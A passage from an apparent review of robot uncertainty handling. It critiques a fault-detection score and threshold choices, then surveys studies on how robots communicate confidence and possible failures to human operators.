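The score that they computed also differs from mutual information. It adds two terms:

κ ≈ σ_θ + σ_s.

The first comes from the errors of five networks that predict normal motion. The second comes from the fraction of sensor readings that the experimenters hid and the length of the delay they introduced. A robot with an unexpected fault wouldn't have these two numbers. The formula adds 0.3 for each step of delay, so the delay length must account for 0.30 of the average score of 0.332 in the delay-only test.

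Banerjee and Goan justify the sum as an upper bound on mutual information. But two large, unrelated uncertainties also give a large sum, even though their mutual information is zero. The proof also assumes that joint entropy can't be negative, which is true for discrete quantities but not for continuous ones such as position and mass.

Even the exact score would not reveal the floor robot's problem. The robot measures its position and speed well, so H(s) and κ are both close to zero, however uncertain the friction is. The robot would therefore be in the normal regime as it drove towards the wall. κ also contains no measure of danger, so a robot with a loose wheel would get the same score in an empty hall as at the top of a staircase.

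In the run that Banerjee and Goan plot, κ spiked before the walker fell, so the score may be useful as a warning. But the experiment didn't test whether tightening constraints or making diagnostic movements would have prevented the falls. The networks stay fixed during operation, so they couldn't learn from a diagnostic movement. Banerjee and Goan suggest adding a second set of networks that keeps learning, and they leave open how quickly the constraints should tighten. The evidence for taking combined faults seriously is much stronger than the evidence for this architecture.

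### Setting the thresholds

Most of these methods compare a number with a threshold that someone has to choose. Banerjee and Goan set their lower threshold at 0.2, just above the 95th percentile of κ during normal walking, and their upper one at 0.5. They describe the upper threshold as lying in the gap between single and combined faults, but it is slightly above even the combined-fault average of 0.496. Setting thresholds this way limits false alarms but doesn't account for how much harm a missed alarm would cause.

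A threshold based on consequences can be very different from Hu's 20%. With the earlier penalties of 100 for a crash and 3 for going slowly, a robot that can't test the floor should slow down if the chance of a wet floor is above 3%. If the penalty for a crash were 1,000, the threshold would be 0.3%. Hu's threshold would remove the wet floor from consideration and let the robot drive at 2.80 m/s. Engineers can calculate the probabilities, but the penalties are partly for whoever is responsible for the people nearby to decide. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend setting the tolerated risk separately for each group, such as patients, visitors and medical staff.

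A single threshold can also make the robot switch back and forth. If the estimated chance of a wet floor varies between 2.9% and 3.1%, a limit of 3% makes the robot alternate between 1.40 and 2.80 m/s. To prevent this, the robot could slow down above 3% and speed up again only below 1%, although it would then sometimes stay slow for longer than necessary. Banerjee and Goan's two thresholds don't prevent such switching because they separate three modes, each with its own behaviour. Under combined faults, the average κ is so close to the upper threshold that small fluctuations would repeatedly switch the robot between modes.

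A robot may be unable to meet a limit set on its uncertainty. The floor robot with an overly generous sensor-error bound could never narrow its range for μ below 0.14. If its designers let it drive only when the range was narrower than 0.10, it would never move, and a stationary robot gets no evidence about friction. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots that rely on avoiding contact may stop so often that people can't work with them. They recommend testing whether unnecessary caution decreases as uncertainty does. The floor robot's designers could avoid the deadlock by setting the limit on its predicted safety margin instead. At 1.40 m/s, the robot is safe over the whole range of μ, so it can start driving and gather evidence about friction as it moves.

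### Telling an operator

When the robot can't resolve the uncertainty itself, it can ask a person. A confidence percentage is easy to display, but people may not know what it refers to. In *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 26 people crossed a road in virtual reality in front of a self-driving car. In some trials, the car braked smoothly and displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with 90% or 20% confidence. In others, it signalled uncertainty by slowing down, speeding up and slowing down again.

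Participants found the display clearer and felt safer with it, but four thought the percentage was the car's battery level. Some said they would wait until it reached 100%, which a well-calibrated system might never display. Irregular braking was harder to interpret, and a few people thought it meant the car was malfunctioning. The car always stopped, so the study doesn't show whether either signal would help people avoid a car that was about to make a mistake.

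Motion may work better for a robot arm. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) showed 55 people animations of an arm and had them choose from six descriptions. The arm repeatedly paused and retreated to express hesitation, and looked from side to side to express curiosity. For every motion, the intended description was the most common choice, and the number of people who chose it ranged from 29 for "curious" to 47 for "confident". However, 14 people thought the hesitant arm was fearful. Even an operator who interprets the motion correctly learns only that the robot is unsure, not whether the problem is a heavy box or a slippery grip.

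People seem to want to know how a robot might fail, as well as how often. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, showed 112 online participants real results from robots doing household tasks, and ran a smaller study with 14 people in person. Success rates had the largest effect on whether participants felt they had enough information, but participants also valued descriptions of how the robot might fail. Someone who knows that a robot may drop a vase can stand ready to catch it, but they couldn't prepare this way if they knew only that the robot succeeds 80% of the time.

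A robot can also report how confident it is of meeting the operator's requirements. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot simulated its task 100 times, compared the results with a minimum acceptable score, and reported its confidence in words such as "fair" or "good". An operator would normally choose the minimum, but the study fixed it at zero. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), the robot reassesses its confidence during the task when observations no longer match its predictions, so the operator doesn't have to rely on an estimate made beforehand.

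There is some evidence that a robot's reports of its own confidence improve people's decisions. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes an experiment in which supervisors who received two kinds of self-confidence report completed more simulated deliveries than other groups. Completed deliveries are stronger evidence than ratings of trust or clarity, because people can feel confident and still be wrong. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025), participants who used one type of display and misjudged what the robot could see still rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7. Outside robotics, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that showing the uncertainty in a forecast made users less confident in their decisions, but their confidence wasn't significantly related to how well they performed.

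If the floor robot reported only "90% confident", the operator would get the same message about the crate in the hall and the floor near the wall. From "The floor may be wet, and stopping could take 2 m", the operator learns what is wrong and why it matters. The operator still needs time to read the message and respond, but at 2.80 m/s the robot covers those 2 m in 0.7 s, so it has to slow down before it asks.
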